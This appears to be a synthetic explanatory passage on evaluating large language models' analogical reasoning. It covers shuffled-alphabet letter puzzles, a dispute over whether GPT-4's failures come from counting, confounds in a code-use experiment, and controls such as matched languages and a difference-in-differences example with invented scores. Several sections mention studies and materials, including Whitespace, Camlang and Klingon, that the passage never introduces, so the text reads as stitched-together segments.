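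Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the failures to counting instead. One of their puzzles uses a shuffled alphabet that starts with *x y l k w b f z t*, goes on with *n j r q a h v g m* and ends with *u o p d i c s e*.

If *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, what does *k w b f* change to? The last letter moves from *v*, the 16th in the list, to *m*, the 18th. Moving *f* two places gives *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*. A solver may see that the last letter has to move the same number of places and still miscount them.

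When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions and solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people did. Its mistakes also suggest that it had trouble with counting. In one type of puzzle, the solver has to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. GPT-4 solved one of ten such puzzles, and that was the only one where it used code to measure the step.

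Lewis and Mitchell object that their puzzles do not require counting. In the same alphabet, *n* comes right after *t* and *s* right after *c*, so if *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*, then *p d i c* changes to *p d i s*. A solver can work this out without knowing that *c* is the 24th letter. This is a good reply for puzzles that move a letter one place, since GPT-4 could always name the next letter. It is less convincing for puzzles that move a letter two places, because the solver has to keep track of the distance.

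The experiment with code does not settle the question, because it changed two conditions at once. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer. With code, it also wrote out its reasoning, which may have helped by itself. GPT-4 was not tested writing out its reasoning without being able to run code. If it had matched people under that condition, the obstacle would have been having to answer immediately, not counting or analogy.

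An answer marked wrong can also follow a valid rule. In one puzzle, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*, and the solver has to change *h r q a j* in the same way. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the puzzle's own alphabet, which gives *j r q a h*. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives *h a q r j*. Of the 50 wrong answers from GPT-4 with code, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, and the share of people's wrong answers that did so was similar, at 39%.

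Counting does not explain every failure that Lewis and Mitchell found. They also tested grids of digits in which the solver has to fill a blank. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's score, which was 81% with digits and 79% with symbols. But when the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the end, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. With the blank at the end, a model can answer by continuing the text. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on a familiar layout, and it shows that unfamiliar symbols are not always what makes a test harder for a model.

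The dispute began over older models, but *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison from November, still treats it as an open question whether high scores on analogies reflect reasoning about relations or learned patterns.

### Controls for a fair test

Before treating a failure as a missing ability, the tester can ask the model to reproduce a correct answer, which would have exposed any problem with the format of the Whitespace programs. People should attempt the task with the same materials and tools, as the linguistics student did with Camlang. The tester should also vary one form of help at a time and accept every answer that follows a valid rule.

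The matched control needs the most thought. Python is a poor control for Brainfuck because it is easier as well as more familiar. A better control would be a restricted Python in which programs may use only eight functions, with names like `move_right()` and `add_one()`, that do exactly what the eight Brainfuck commands do. If GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by hand in Brainfuck and 31 in restricted Python, the unfamiliar notation would explain very little of its failure, but it would explain a great deal if the second number were 70. The function names are longer than Brainfuck's symbols, so the tester would also have to check that length and tokenization did not cause any difference.

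Another approach is to change how familiar a model is with a language without changing the language. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving their explanation would take an experiment like this, with an artificial language and different amounts of training. Suppose a program generates two small programming languages, A and B, with the same number of commands and solutions of the same length. The tester scores a model on both languages, trains a copy on text in A that includes none of the test problems, and scores the copy on both. The scores below are invented for illustration.

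| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 25% |
| After training on A | 61% | 33% |
| Change | +39 | +8 |

The rise of 8 points in B shows what the model gained from general practice, such as getting used to the form of the answers. Subtracting it gives the effect of familiarity with A:

(61 − 22) − (33 − 25) = 31 points.

This comparison, which statisticians call a difference-in-differences, cancels out any difficulty that affects a language equally before and after training. Without language B, the tester would have attributed all 39 points to familiarity. Some of the rise in Klingon scores that Jeong and colleagues achieved with further training may likewise have come from practice at translation in general.

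If the model scores 95% in Python, its shortfall in A before training was 73 points. Familiarity accounts for 31 of those points and general practice for 8. The other 34 remain after training, either because A is hard or because the model needed more text. If there are only 80 problems per language and the four scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 31-point estimate is about 20 points either way. Using 320 problems per language would halve that margin.
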